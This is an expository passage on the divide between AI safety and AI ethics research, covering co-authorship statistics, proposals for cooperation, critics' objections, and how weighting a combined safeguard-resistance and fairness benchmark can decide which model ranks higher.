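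Other shared concerns get little attention. Among the papers that tried to bridge the fields, 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed public oversight, such as audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 from AI ethics did. Only six of the 163 papers discussed whether individually safe systems could be dangerous together, although the theory of accumulative risk depends on the answer.

Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom in safety and ethics research. They used keywords and a language model to search 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%.

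Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of co-authors. A chain of at most five links connected 16.9% of the pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. When they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random in the same network, the figure was modestly higher, at 21.5%.

The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection is fragile and depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when field labels were assigned at random, so most of the concentration comes from the usual pattern of a few researchers having many co-authors.

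Their data also show more overlap than the 83.1% suggests. About half of the researchers with at least two papers used keywords from both fields. The study left out preprints (papers posted online before peer review), which are common in AI safety. Few collaborations also do not necessarily mean few shared ideas, because people can learn from work in another field without writing a paper with anyone in it.

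### Proposals for joint work and the case against them

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in 2019 that researchers could find common ground between near-term and long-term concerns. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas later proposed that the two camps cooperate on a few policies without settling their deeper disagreements. Sætra and Danaher give algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI as examples.

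Sætra and Danaher suggest managing AI's risks the way companies manage other risks. A chemical company can deal with spills this year while preparing for long-term changes that threaten its whole business. People from both camps would place each danger on a chart of likelihood and impact, then decide whether to accept it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. This would at least make each side explain its priorities. But it would not settle which priorities are right, because someone would still have to estimate the likelihood of extinction and compare its impact with that of bias.

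Roytburg and Miller want conferences with joint sessions and reviewers from both AI safety and AI ethics. They also propose that the two fields exchange methods. Safety researchers' techniques for examining a model's internal calculations could help auditors find bias, and ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in design could help decide which values a model should follow. These proposals are sensible because each field can benefit without giving up its own priorities.

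Some critics do not want an alliance. Emily Bender accuses people concerned with existential risk of ignoring earlier work, and has said they are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres link longtermism to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubt that people who hold such views would agree to fill in a chart of risks together.

Bristow and colleagues find that AI safety and AI ethics researchers disagree about values as well as about how likely AI is to escape control. Safety researchers tend to want the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Knowing more about AI could resolve the disagreement about likelihood, but not necessarily the one about values.

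Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation on shared problems but warn that it can produce a false consensus. A company might adopt the language of fairness or safety to hide that its priorities haven't changed. Their study also leaves out conflicts that may be impossible to reconcile, and they accept that confrontation may sometimes be more useful than compromise.

Roytburg and Miller's proposal for shared benchmarks shows how cooperation could hide such a conflict. They want tests that check both whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and whether it treats groups fairly. Suppose model A scores 95 for resistance and 70 for fairness, while model B scores 80 and 90. If both count equally, B wins by 85 to 82.5. If resistance counts double, A wins by about 87 to 83. Whoever chooses the weights decides which model wins, but someone who sees only the final score would not know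 that the result depended on them. Publishing the two scores separately would keep the disagreement visible, but developers could still train their models to do well on the test, which would make each score a less reliable measure of resistance or fairness.
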